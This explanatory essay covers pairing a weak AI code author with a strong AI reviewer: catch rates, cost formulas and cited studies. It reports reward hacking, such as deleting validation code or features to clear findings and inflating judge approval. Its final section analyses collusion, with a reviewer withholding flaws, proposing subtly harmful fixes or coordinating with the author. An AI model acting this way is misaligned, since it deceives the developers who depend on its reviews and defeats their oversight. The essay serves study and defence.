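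A team could measure reviewers' attention directly by adding known flaws to a few pull requests, recording how many the reviewers catch, and removing the flaws before merging. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 flaws, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. Real bugs from the project's history work better than simple artificial ones, which reviewers find more easily.

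A team can run the same test on a model by putting one known flaw at the beginning, middle or end of a long change and running a fresh review each time. If the catch rate falls toward the end, the team should divide the change. If the rate is equally low everywhere, a larger budget or a stronger model is more likely to help.

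## What happens when the author learns from the reviews

A review can affect the author model in two ways. The author can read the findings and revise one pull request, which leaves its weights unchanged. Or developers can train the author on the reviewer's judgments, which changes how it writes all its later code.

### What a finding has to contain

Suppose the reviewer of the `can_edit` change writes only that the phone app has weak access control. A weak author might add a check to the phone app's code and leave `can_edit` unsafe for the next page that calls it. It would be more useful for the reviewer to name the function, explain that a suspended user can still edit documents from a phone, and state the goal that `can_edit` itself must refuse suspended users.

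*Fixed or Deleted?* measured how well models act on findings that give a location and a repair goal but no code. Its test set had 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects, mostly violations of project rules, such as a ban on database code that imports web pages. Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times without help and five times with findings from a commercial checker. A run counted as a repair only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

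| Author model | Repaired without findings | Repaired with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% |

Most of the gain came from rules that don't appear in the code. When a defect was visible in the code, all three models repaired it almost every time without help. A weak author can therefore often make a repair it would not have thought of.

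The experiment is weaker evidence of how often a reviewer would produce such findings. The checker already had each project's rules, and the paper's author works for the company that sells the checker. Comments from GitHub Copilot's reviewer didn't significantly change the repair rate, but Copilot hadn't received the checker's rules, so it may have missed the violations.

### How a correct finding leads to a bad fix

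One pull request in the same study added a required parameter to a shared function and left four existing calls without it. The checker reported one of the four. In four of its five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had fixed the whole problem every time it worked without findings. The larger models gave the parameter a default value, which fixed all four calls. A weak author may treat the findings as a complete list, so the reviewer should report every affected place or say that there may be others.

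Authors also sometimes remove a violation by deleting the new file that contains it, which removes the feature too. Even when given the checker's findings, the small, medium and large models removed the feature in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs. These numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0 when the checker also reported deleted files. But in two Python pull requests, some runs got past this check by keeping the file and deleting the validation code inside it, which satisfied the rule but left the data unchecked.

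The broadest test of this step is a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which scores a review by the repair it leads to. They turned 234 human reviewers' comments from 184 pull requests into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. Four AI tools reviewed the pull requests, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, revised the code using only the tools' comments.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, 42 tests that run the code | Passed, 192 tests that inspect its text or structure | Passed, all tests |
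|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

The human comments score 100%, but only because the researchers discarded every comment that the revising agent couldn't turn into a passing repair.

The totals are low partly because of disagreement about what deserves a comment. Two of the researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% of them useful. Tests that inspect the code's text can also reject a valid repair written another way. On the tests that run the code, Codex did as well as Claude Code with a quarter as many comments, though 42 tests are too few to show that the two are equally good.

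### Why the revised change needs a new review

A reviewer that checks only whether its own finding is gone will approve a change that deletes the flagged code instead of fixing it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Fable's success rate when working without findings would have been 80% by this standard, instead of 45%.

Revision can also add new flaws. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that needed another fix after merging. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits before merging had 6.1 times the odds of a follow-up fix. If the usual chance is 10%, the chance for such a pull request is about 40%. This suggests that a change that has been through many rounds deserves more suspicion, even if the last review was clean. It doesn't prove that revision adds flaws, because hard tasks probably cause both the extra commits and the later fixes.

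The second review should therefore cover the whole revised diff and compare it with the original request. It also needs the power to block the merge, because in six runs the checker reported that the author had deleted the feature and the author still didn't restore it in its remaining session.

These authors made accidental mistakes. An author that hides flaws on purpose learns from each round of findings which disguise failed. If every new disguise has an independent 25% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. A team can limit the number of rounds and send a change to a person if serious new flaws keep appearing in it.

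### Training the author on the reviewer's scores

In a typical training step, the author model writes several changes for the same task and the reviewer scores each one. The training software then adjusts the author's weights to make changes that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. If the reviewer's score is the only reward, the author learns to produce whatever the reviewer approves. Earning a high score without doing the task well is usually called reward hacking.

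Take an invented reviewer that catches ordinary bugs but almost never notices a missing permission check. It approves 90% of sound changes, 10% of changes with an ordinary bug and 95% of changes with a missing check. The last rate is slightly higher than the first because code without the check is shorter and gives the reviewer less to object to. Suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of change by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%:

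| Rounds of training | Sound | Ordinary bug | Missing check | Approved by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 4% | 28% | 88% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.5% | 31% | 91% |
| 10 | 59% | 0% | 41% | 92% |
| 20 | 46% | 0% | 54% | 93% |

The code improves at first because the reviewer is right about ordinary bugs. Then it gets worse while approval keeps rising. If the reviewer approved sound changes and missing checks equally often, the missing checks would level off at 29%, since the reward wouldn't discourage them. Even if the author has no intention to deceive, its remaining flaws end up being ones the reviewer misses, much as a dishonest author's would.

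*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested which weakness a model exploits first. For each bad pattern, the researchers multiplied how often the author produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the author first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. The tasks were mathematics problems, and the researchers had planted the patterns in the author beforehand to make them common enough to study.

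Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A common training method divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the judge approves a share q of the answers, an approved answer gets a weight of

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

In training, an approved answer gets a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only one approved out of eight, and about 0.4 if seven are approved. When a weak author rarely solves the task, a bad answer that the reviewer wrongly approves can be the only approved one in its group, and training then reinforces it strongly. Giving a weak author tasks beyond its ability is therefore especially risky if the reviewer's score is the reward.

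### Experiments with model judges

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen models on their own verdicts about their answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. A stronger judge, three and a half times the author's size, gave only partial protection. It accepted 57% of the author's wrong answers before training and 77% afterward. Zhou had suppressed the author's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. When the author could reason normally and got most answers right, the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller.

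When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the author's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to about 1%. The patch verifier described earlier applies a similar idea to code by working out the intended repair before it sees the finished patch.

Experiments with code show similar problems. The Qwen team at Alibaba, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), trained models to build web pages. When the judge was given only the code and screenshots, the models learned to pad their pages with more and more styling code and scripts. Training with a judge that was given recordings of the page in use avoided this and produced better pages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, reports that models rewarded only for security or quality learned to write empty code, which avoids vulnerabilities in the same way that deleting a feature clears a review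 finding.

Combining the judge's score with test results can help. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) trained a coding agent with three kinds of reward. The agent solved 51.8% of a standard set of software issues when trained on test results alone, and 54.8% when the reward also included a model's score between 0 and 1. With the combined reward, a finished change that solved the issue earned 1 plus the score, and one that didn't earned only the score. The judge could therefore rank two failures but never place a failure above a success.

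Shum and colleagues also compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking the best of many attempts. Training stayed stable with one judge but collapsed with the other. The judge that led to the collapse was worse at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones across the whole set, and its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. A reviewer that is good at choosing between finished changes may therefore still harm training when its judgments are used as rewards.

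Tests don't remove the problem either. *CoHARL* (2026) mentions a pilot that combined tests and a judge in the reward, where the share of fabricated completions rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps. In the Qwen team's experiments with test rewards, 28.6% of attempts passed the tests using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the original fix. Penalizing these shortcuts during training cut the figure to 0.6%. But the same monitor imposed the penalties and counted the shortcuts, so the 0.6% excludes any it missed.

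A judge much larger than the author model can still overlook errors that a syntax check would catch. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a large Qwen model judged answers from a much smaller model trained on a strong judge's rewards. Two-thirds of the answers weren't valid Python, mostly because of mismatched brackets, and the judge approved 61% of those. It is unknown why the smaller model wrote invalid code, and a version trained on test results had the same defect, so this isn't evidence that the smaller model learned to fool the judge.

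Developers can look for reward hacking by having a second judge score samples throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family and treats divergence between the two judges' scores as a warning. This works only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's blind spot. In Zhou's experiment, judges from three families together still accepted 55% of the trained author's wrong answers.

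### CriticGPT and its successors

Trained code critics date back to CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI introduced in 2024. OpenAI built it to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training catch mistakes they were overlooking. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained the critic to score well with it.

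CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues describe this as a preference over human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes it as a preference over ChatGPT's. CriticGPT also invented bugs, though people working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone. It had trained on short answers with errors that could be pointed to in one place, so it was poorly suited to a flaw like Wasmtime's.

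OpenAI replaced this approach with reviewers that can search a repository and run code, starting with GPT-5-Codex. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical use.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a critic on attempts by coding agents, with a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the test result and −1 if it doesn't. This needs no human ratings, but the critic learns to approve bugs that the tests miss. For example, if no test checks whether a suspended user can edit a document, the critic is rewarded for approving code that lets them.

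### Why OpenAI separates the two checks

In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues explained why OpenAI uses different checkers to train its author model and to review pull requests. The training checker favors recall over precision and can receive extra information about the task, so it can judge the code without having to infer what the developer wanted. The deployed reviewer has to work from incomplete requests and keep developers' trust.

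They also warn that an author trained too hard to satisfy one checker may pick up habits that make later review worse, such as writing overly cautious or stylized code. In the invented example, 54% of the author's changes lack a permission check after 20 rounds. If the checker from training also reviews the pull requests, it approves 95% of those changes, so 51% of all changes go through with the flaw. With a separate reviewer that misses a quarter of such flaws, about 14% of all changes would go through with it. The benefit depends on the checker and the separate reviewer missing different flaws, which is uncertain at OpenAI because the author and the deployed reviewer are the same underlying model.

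A team can undo this separation without noticing if it fine-tunes a cheap open-weight author on its own merged pull requests, because the deployed reviewer approved those changes. Before training, the team should at least remove changes that developers later reverted or had to fix.

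## What the arrangement costs and when the stronger model should write the code

A weak author makes writing cheaper, but the team then pays for the review, for the time people spend on findings, and for the flaws that still get through. For accidental flaws, the expected cost of one change is

cost = writing + review + human time on findings + e(1 − R)L

where e is the author's error rate, R is the share of this author's flaws that the reviewer catches, and L is the average loss from an escaped defect. The formula assumes that somebody fixes every flaw the reviewer catches.

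### When a cheap author saves money

In an invented example, the weak author writes a change for $0.10, a strong review costs $0.20, and the strong model would write the change for $1.00. The weak author makes a mistake in 10% of changes, the reviewer catches 75% of those mistakes, and the strong author makes a mistake in 1% of changes. Leaving human time aside, the costs are

weak author with strong review = 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.25 × L = 0.30 + 0.025L

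strong author alone = 1.00 + 0.01L

Having the weaker model write the code and the stronger one review it saves $0.70 per change compared with having the stronger model write it alone, but it lets through 25 flaws per 1,000 changes instead of 10. If L is the cost of one escaped flaw, the two options cost the same when 0.015L = 0.70, so the reviewed pair is cheaper only when L is below about $47, or 47 minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. Many flaws in production code take longer than that to find and fix, but a flaw in a throwaway script may not.

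L is the average cost of an escaped defect, so a few expensive failures can account for most of it. If 99 out of 100 escaped defects cost $20 each and the last one costs $10,000, the average is about $120, and having the stronger model write the code is cheaper.

The general formula for the break-even loss is

L = (strong writing − weak writing − review) / (weak author's error rate × (1 − R) − strong author's error rate)

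Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $47 |
| Strong writing costs $0.50 | $13 |
| Strong writing costs $2.00 | $113 |
| Weak writing costs $0.40 | $27 |
| Review costs $0.60 | $20 |
| Weak author errs in 5% of changes | $280 |
| Weak author errs in 20% | $18 |
| Strong author errs in 0.5% | $35 |
| Strong author errs in 2% | $140 |
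| Reviewer catches 60% | $23 |
| Reviewer catches 85% | $140 |
| Reviewer catches 90% | None, the pair is always cheaper |

Whether the stronger model should write the code depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, which is much harder to determine than prices. If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 of the author's bugs in a test, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, and the break-even loss anywhere from $19 to several hundred dollars.

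### A strong author with a review

The team could also have the strong model write the code and then review it in a fresh session. If that review also catches 75% of flaws, the cost is 1.20 + 0.0025L:

| Loss per escaped defect | Weak author, strong review | Strong author alone | Strong author, strong review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.80 | $1.20 | $1.25 |
| $40 | $1.30 | $1.40 | $1.30 |
| $200 | $5.30 | $3.00 | $1.70 |
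| $1,000 | $25.30 | $11.00 | $3.70 |

With these numbers, the strong author alone is never the cheapest choice. The reviewed weak author is cheapest below $40, and the reviewed strong author is cheapest above it. (Below about $3, the weak author without any review is cheaper still.)

A reviewer would probably catch fewer than 75% of a strong author's mistakes, because they are harder to spot and a reviewer of the same strength is likely to make some of the same ones. In the programming contests that Xiang and colleagues used, Claude fixed only 3 of its own 10 failing drafts. At a 30% catch rate, using the strong author without a review is cheapest between $47 and $67, and adding a review saves money only above $67.

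### Human time

Human time can easily cost more than the models. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly flags 10% of sound changes. It then flags 16.5% of the weak author's changes, 7.5% correctly and 9% wrongly. If a person spends ten minutes on each flagged change, at $60 an hour, that adds an average of $1.65 to every change, flagged or not. This is more than twice the $0.70 saving, so the reviewed pair would cost more than the strong author alone even if escaped defects cost nothing.

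Long reviews add to the cost of human time. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review in CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang, He and colleagues. If a person spent one minute on each, their time would cost about $6, twice the price of the review. The CRBugBench paper also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which pull requests took longer to close on average when automated review was used.

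Sending the findings to the author model is much cheaper. If every flagged change needs another round of writing and review at $0.30, this adds about $0.05 per change and lowers the break-even loss from $47 to $43. A person still has to handle the cases the two models can't resolve.

### What the models cost in late 2026

Yang, He and colleagues found that a thorough review by Opus 5 used an average of 2.9 million input tokens and 39,000 output tokens and cost $2.97. The input is large because an agent resends the whole conversation at every step. About 97% of it was cached, meaning the provider had already processed it and charged much less for it.

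The prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, *Claude Haiku 5.5* and *Pricing*, and from OpenAI's September 2026 price list. The last column applies them to the tokens in an average Opus 5 review, including the surcharge for storing text in the cache:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Same review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $5.95 |
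| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $3.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.19 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $1.19 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.06 |

These are rough estimates because each model would use a different number of tokens. Haiku's prices are also five times higher for prompts above 100,000 tokens, which an agent can reach late in a session.

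So $0.20 is too low for a thorough review by a strong model, though it may be enough for a quick one. Anthropic's multi-agent review service costs far more, averaging $15 to $25 per review according to the company's *Code Review*. If the team runs it after every push (upload of new commits), reviewing a pull request with five pushes would cost $75 to $125. At those prices, a strong model could write most changes several times.

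*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) reports what it cost to have a model write code for the 50 hardest tasks in a coding benchmark. At low effort, Claude Fable 5 cost $5.35 per task and solved 11.5% of the tasks. At maximum effort, it cost $19.00 per task and solved 30.9%. The same tokens would cost 20% to 80% as much at Fable 5.2's prices, depending on how much of the input was cached. Ordinary changes should cost much less.

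Whether the arrangement saves money on models depends mainly on how many tokens writing takes compared with reviewing. Suppose that Haiku 5.5 is the weak author, that Opus 5.5 is the strong model, and that both would need the same number of tokens to write a change. With the $1.82 review and the error rates from the invented example, the results are:

| Tokens for writing, compared with reviewing | Haiku writes, Opus reviews | Opus writes alone | Break-even loss |
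|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $1.88 | $1.82 | None, Opus alone is always cheaper |
| Twice as many | $1.94 | $3.64 | $113 |
| Five times as many | $2.12 | $9.09 | $465 |

Using a weaker model as the author makes most sense for tasks that take many attempts but produce a change that is quick to check, such as tracking down the cause of a failing test. For a short edit in a complicated system, the reviewer has to read nearly as much as the author, so the stronger model might as well write it. On Xiang and colleagues' short contest problems, the weak author and its reviewer together cost about twice as much per task as the strong author alone.

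Token prices can also make having the stronger model write the code look more expensive than it is. Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort on one coding benchmark at a third of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a lower estimated cost per task than for earlier models, despite higher token prices. Both sources describe their own companies' products, and neither compares a weak model with a strong one. Still, a team should test the strong model at low effort before building a two-model system.

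### Reviewing only the risky changes

A review of a particular change is worth paying for if

probability of a flaw × R × L > cost of the review

If a review costs $0.20 and catches 75% of flaws, and a missed flaw costs $50, the review is worth running when the probability of a flaw is above about 0.5%. Most changes by a model that errs 10% of the time would exceed that threshold, so skipping reviews saves little. With a $20 review, a $500 loss and the same catch rate, the threshold is about 5%, and choosing carefully which changes to review can save a lot.

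The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses fixed rules to decide how many AI agents review a change, as it describes in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). A change of at most 10 lines in at most 20 files gets two agents, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four. Larger changes get at least seven, and so does any change to a file whose path suggests security, such as `auth/`. For the smallest changes, Cloudflare also replaces its strongest model with a mid-sized one.

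sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) lists the company's average costs in the first 30 days as $0.20, $0.67 and $1.68 for the three levels. The two cheaper levels handled about 40% of the reviews but only 15% of the spending. Even if every small change would have cost $1.68 in a full review, the rules saved less than 30%. The true saving is probably smaller, because a full review of a small change should cost less than average.

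The strongest model never reviews small changes to files with harmless names, so it can't catch flaws in them. The earlier change to `can_edit`, which let suspended users edit documents, replaced a single line. It would get a full review if the function were in `auth/permissions.py`, but only the smallest review if it were in `documents/helpers.py`.

Cloudflare removes third-party code, lists of exact dependency versions and most files with a marker such as `@generated` before any model reads the change. This saves tokens on code that is rarely worth reviewing, but an untrusted model could try to hide a flaw by adding the marker itself. Anthropic suggests machine-written branches as a common candidate for skipping review, but in this arrangement, skipping them could exempt the code that the reviewer is supposed to check.

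A team can also choose the reviewer by type of change. Yang, He and colleagues found that Opus 5's advantage over other models was largest on new features and bug fixes and much smaller on refactorings, which suggests using a cheaper reviewer for refactorings. But the Wasmtime vulnerability came from a refactoring, so a small average advantage doesn't mean they are safe.

### A cheap first pass

In a cascade, a cheap reviewer reads every change and sends only the suspicious ones to the strong reviewer. Suppose the cheap pass costs $0.02 and flags 60% of the flawed changes and 15% of the sound ones. It passes on 19.5% of the weak author's changes, and the average cost of review falls from $0.20 to about $0.06. But if the strong reviewer confirms 90% of the flaws it receives, the cascade catches only 54% of all flaws instead of 75%. The additional missed flaws outweigh the saving if each one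 costs more than about $7.

The strong model never sees the 40% of flaws that the cheap reviewer misses, and these are likely to be the subtle ones it is most useful for catching. Setting the cheap reviewer to flag more changes would let fewer flaws through, but it would also send more sound changes to the strong model, until the cascade saved almost nothing.

Cloudflare uses a different cascade for its larger changes. Mid-sized models look for bugs and security problems, and a stronger coordinator merges their findings, discards doubtful ones and decides whether to block the change. The coordinator can open the source code to check an uncertain finding. This should reduce false alarms, but nothing specifically directs the coordinator to a flaw that none of the other models reported.

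It is safer to have a cheap reviewer deal with obvious mistakes first and then have the strong model read the whole revised change. The strong model still sees every change but has fewer simple problems to report. It should reach its own verdict before seeing the cheap reviewer's, which could otherwise anchor it. This saves little money, however, because the team still pays for a strong review of every change.

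Using a cheaper reviewer for everything may be the better way to save money. In CRBugBench, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved 78% of Opus 5's recall at 21% of the cost. Opus 5 cost $2.35 more per review and caught 16 more bugs in every 100 flawed changes. If one change in ten has a bug, each additional bug caught costs about $146, so Opus 5 is worth the extra money only if a missed bug costs more than that.

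### Asking a stronger model for advice

A weak author can also consult a stronger adviser while it works. In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the author model decides when to ask. The system sends the adviser the whole conversation, including files the author has read and the results of its commands. The adviser, which has no tools, returns a plan or a correction, and the author continues. Anthropic suggests asking before committing to an approach, when stuck on an error, and before declaring the task complete.

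The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens long, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the adviser's reasoning. At Opus 5.5's prices, reading an 80,000-token conversation costs $0.32 and producing 1,600 tokens costs about $0.03. One consultation costs about $0.35, compared with $1.82 for the review, because the adviser writes far less and reads the conversation once instead of at every step.

In Anthropic's launch tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on a set of software issues and cost 11.9% less. However, Sonnet used its reasoning mode only when it worked alone and a special prompt only when it had an adviser, so the saving may come partly from these differences.

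A later test used Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that the pair scored within 10% of Fable 5 alone on difficult coding tasks, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* puts the pair's performance at about 92% of Fable 5's, with roughly one request for advice per task. If Fable 5 cost $5 per task and solved 60% of the tasks, the pair would save $1.85 per task but fail on about five more in every 100. The pair would be the better choice only if each additional failure cost less than about $39.

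The adviser never sees flaws that the author introduces after asking its last question. It also can't check code that the author never opened. If the author had looked only at the login page when making the `can_edit` change, the conversation would contain nothing about the phone app, and the adviser couldn't search for it. The author's reasoning might also persuade the adviser that the change is safe.

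A weak author may not recognize that it needs help. Anthropic found that reminding Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult the adviser raised its pass rate by about 7 points, while the same reminder made no measurable difference for Sonnet. Consulting the adviser too early can hurt performance, because the author has not yet gathered the facts the adviser needs. On tasks where the author normally first consulted the adviser at step seven or later, a reminder at step two was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points.

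If a call to the adviser fails, for example because the service is overloaded, the author continues without advice. When Opus 5.5 is the adviser, its advice is encrypted, so the author can use it but the team can't read it. An author that hid flaws on purpose could also skip the adviser. A team that uses an adviser therefore still needs a review of the finished change. In the Haiku and Opus example, one consultation would raise the price of a reviewed change by about $0.35.

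## Collusion, and how the design compares with a weaker trusted monitor

These cost estimates assume that the reviewer reports every flaw it finds. But a strong reviewer could find a flaw and not report it, either for reasons of its own or because it is cooperating with the author model.

### How collusion differs from an honest miss

In code review, collusion is cooperation between author and reviewer to let through a flaw that the reviewer could have reported. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion more broadly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. People disagree about whether collusion has to be secret. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that the word only expresses disapproval, but one reader replied that collusion is a secret agreement. This matters little in code review, because a reviewer that approves a flaw it has found is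 hiding that flaw from the team.

The `can_edit` change, which let suspended users edit documents, could get through review in several ways. All of them leave the same record, an approval with no findings:

| What happened | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer never looked at the phone app | Inability, perhaps a blind spot it shares with the author | A stronger or different reviewer |
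| The reviewer found the problem but thought it too doubtful or minor to report | Leniency | Better instructions or a lower reporting threshold |
| The reviewer knew the problem was serious and hid it for its own reasons | Withholding | A check that the reviewer doesn't control |
| The author left out the check on purpose, and the reviewer helped by hiding it | Collusion | A check that neither model controls |

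Asking the reviewer afterwards doesn't settle whether it had a blind spot or colluded. A reviewer with a blind spot will often confirm a flaw once somebody points it out, and a colluding one could do the same and call it an oversight.

The two models could collude without exchanging messages. Economists call collusion tacit when firms keep prices high just by watching and matching each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that AI systems can also end up coordinating because of a common cause, which could include similar training.

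### What collusion requires

Collusion requires a shared aim, a way to recognize or coordinate with the other model, and a low chance of being caught. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists similar conditions from economics, where collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and face weak outside monitoring. One author model and one reviewer model that handle every pull request fit this description quite well.

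Models that collude need not share a malicious aim. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which one model secretly undermined a research project it objected to. In separate experiments, other models misreported an AI's refusal to follow instructions because they agreed with its reasons. The researchers warn that if both happened in the same system, the people relying on it would not learn of the sabotage.

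A weak author may be less likely to have stable aims beyond its task, although that is a guess. But the author and reviewer could still share such aims despite the difference in capability, because a company's small and large models often come from similar data and training methods.

The capability gap makes coordination depend mostly on the reviewer. A weak author may be unable to hide a signal or understand one, but a strong reviewer may not need a signal, because it can recognize a flaw and work out what the flaw would allow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that older models could sometimes pass hidden messages to each other, and that more capable models did so more often.

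Two copies of one model have another advantage in colluding, since each can predict the other. An agent facing a near-copy might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating is safe. This is a reason to worry when the same product writes and reviews the code, as happened in most AI reviews of agent-written code on public GitHub.

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues more generally that collusion gets harder as the number of parties grows and as they differ more in capabilities, knowledge and roles. The usual objection is that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate if they all gain from it. That objection is weaker when one of the two models is small and cheap, but this doesn't address the case of a strong reviewer that doesn't need the other model's help.

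The chance of being caught depends on who else could find the flaw. Let G be what the reviewer gains, by its own aims, if the flaw goes through, C what it loses if somebody catches it withholding the flaw, and p the chance that somebody does. Withholding pays if

p < G / (G + C)

If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to be below 10%. A weak author's crude flaws are risky to withhold because a person or a cheaper model might notice them, while a subtle flaw that only the strongest available model can find is much safer.

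Even when someone catches a reviewer withholding a flaw, the omission can look like an honest mistake, because the best reviewers miss about a quarter of vulnerabilities. If a reviewer with that miss rate withheld one in every 50 flaws it found, its miss rate would rise from 25% to 26.5%. A team would need about 6,600 known flaws for an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual significance level.

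Warning models that they are being monitored may not deter collusion much either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that such warnings generally reduced collusion only marginally among agents that make market decisions. In one setup, telling an agent that somebody would monitor its thoughts made it collude more.

### What a strong reviewer could do alone

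A reviewer can do harm without colluding with the author. In the earlier cost example, the weak author makes mistakes in 100 of 1,000 changes, and the reviewer finds 75 of them. A reviewer with harmful goals could report 74 and withhold the one most useful to it. The author would have made that mistake by accident, and the reviewer's catch rate would fall by one percentage point.

The reviewer could also report a real flaw and propose a harmful fix. For `can_edit`, it might restore the check for suspended users but exempt a type of account that shouldn't be exempt. A weak author is unlikely to notice, and the reviewer, which is the strongest model in the system, would then approve code it wrote itself.

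Collusion would make an untrustworthy reviewer more dangerous mainly by giving it more flaws to choose from, since the model writing the code could plant them on purpose. A team that worries only about collusion would miss the simpler problem that the reviewer could let accidental flaws through on its own.

### The reverse design

Trusted monitoring doesn't rely on the strong model's honesty. MAIA's *Week 5*, a course outline from an AI safety group at MIT, describes it as a core technique of AI control. Researchers in that field ask whether people could prevent a catastrophe even if a model were actively working against them. This is a more pessimistic assumption than scalable oversight researchers make when they try to help overseers judge work too complex for them to assess directly.

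| | Strong reviewer, weak author | Trusted monitor, strong author |
|---|---|---|
| Who is stronger | The reviewer | The author |
| Who is trusted | Neither, unless the team has separate evidence | The monitor |
| Missed through inability | Fewer flaws, mostly subtle ones | More flaws, because the monitor is weaker and a strong author's accidental mistakes are harder to spot |
| Missed through unwillingness | An unknown share, possibly including the worst flaws | Very few, if the trust is justified |
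| What the team gives up | The strong model's better code | The strong model's better review |

To compare the two reviewers fairly, suppose that both read the same changes. Let s be the share of flaws that the strong reviewer misses when it is willing to report everything, q the chance that it withholds a flaw it could report, and t the share that the trusted monitor misses. The strong reviewer misses fewer flaws if

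q + (1 − q)s < t

which is the same as

q < (t − s) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.25 and t = 0.60, q has to be below about 0.47. The strong reviewer could withhold four in ten of the flaws it was able to report and still miss fewer than the monitor, at 55% against 60%. Other values give very different limits:

| Strong reviewer's miss rate when willing (s) | Trusted monitor's miss rate (t) | Strong reviewer misses fewer flaws if q is below |
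|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 47% |
| 25% | 45% | 27% |
| 25% | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% |

The leading models missed about 25% of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench, and the small model GPT-6 Luna missed about 45%. If a team had good reason to trust a model as capable as Luna, the limit on q would be 27%. These miss rates were measured on accidental flaws, and both s and t could be much higher for flaws that an author has hidden.

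The inequality treats all flaws as equally harmful, which flatters the strong reviewer. Suppose that 10 of 100 flaws are severe and that a hostile reviewer withholds all 10 but reports the others honestly. Its average q is only 10%. With s = 0.25 and t = 0.60, the results are:

| | Severe flaws missed | Ordinary flaws missed | All flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewer | 10 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
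| Trusted monitor | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The strong reviewer misses far fewer flaws, but using it leads to more damage if a severe flaw is more than about eight times as harmful as an ordinary one. A team should therefore apply the inequality separately to each kind of flaw. q is probably close to zero for a typo or a slow database query, but a team has much less reason to assume that for a change to access controls or to the system that monitors the models.

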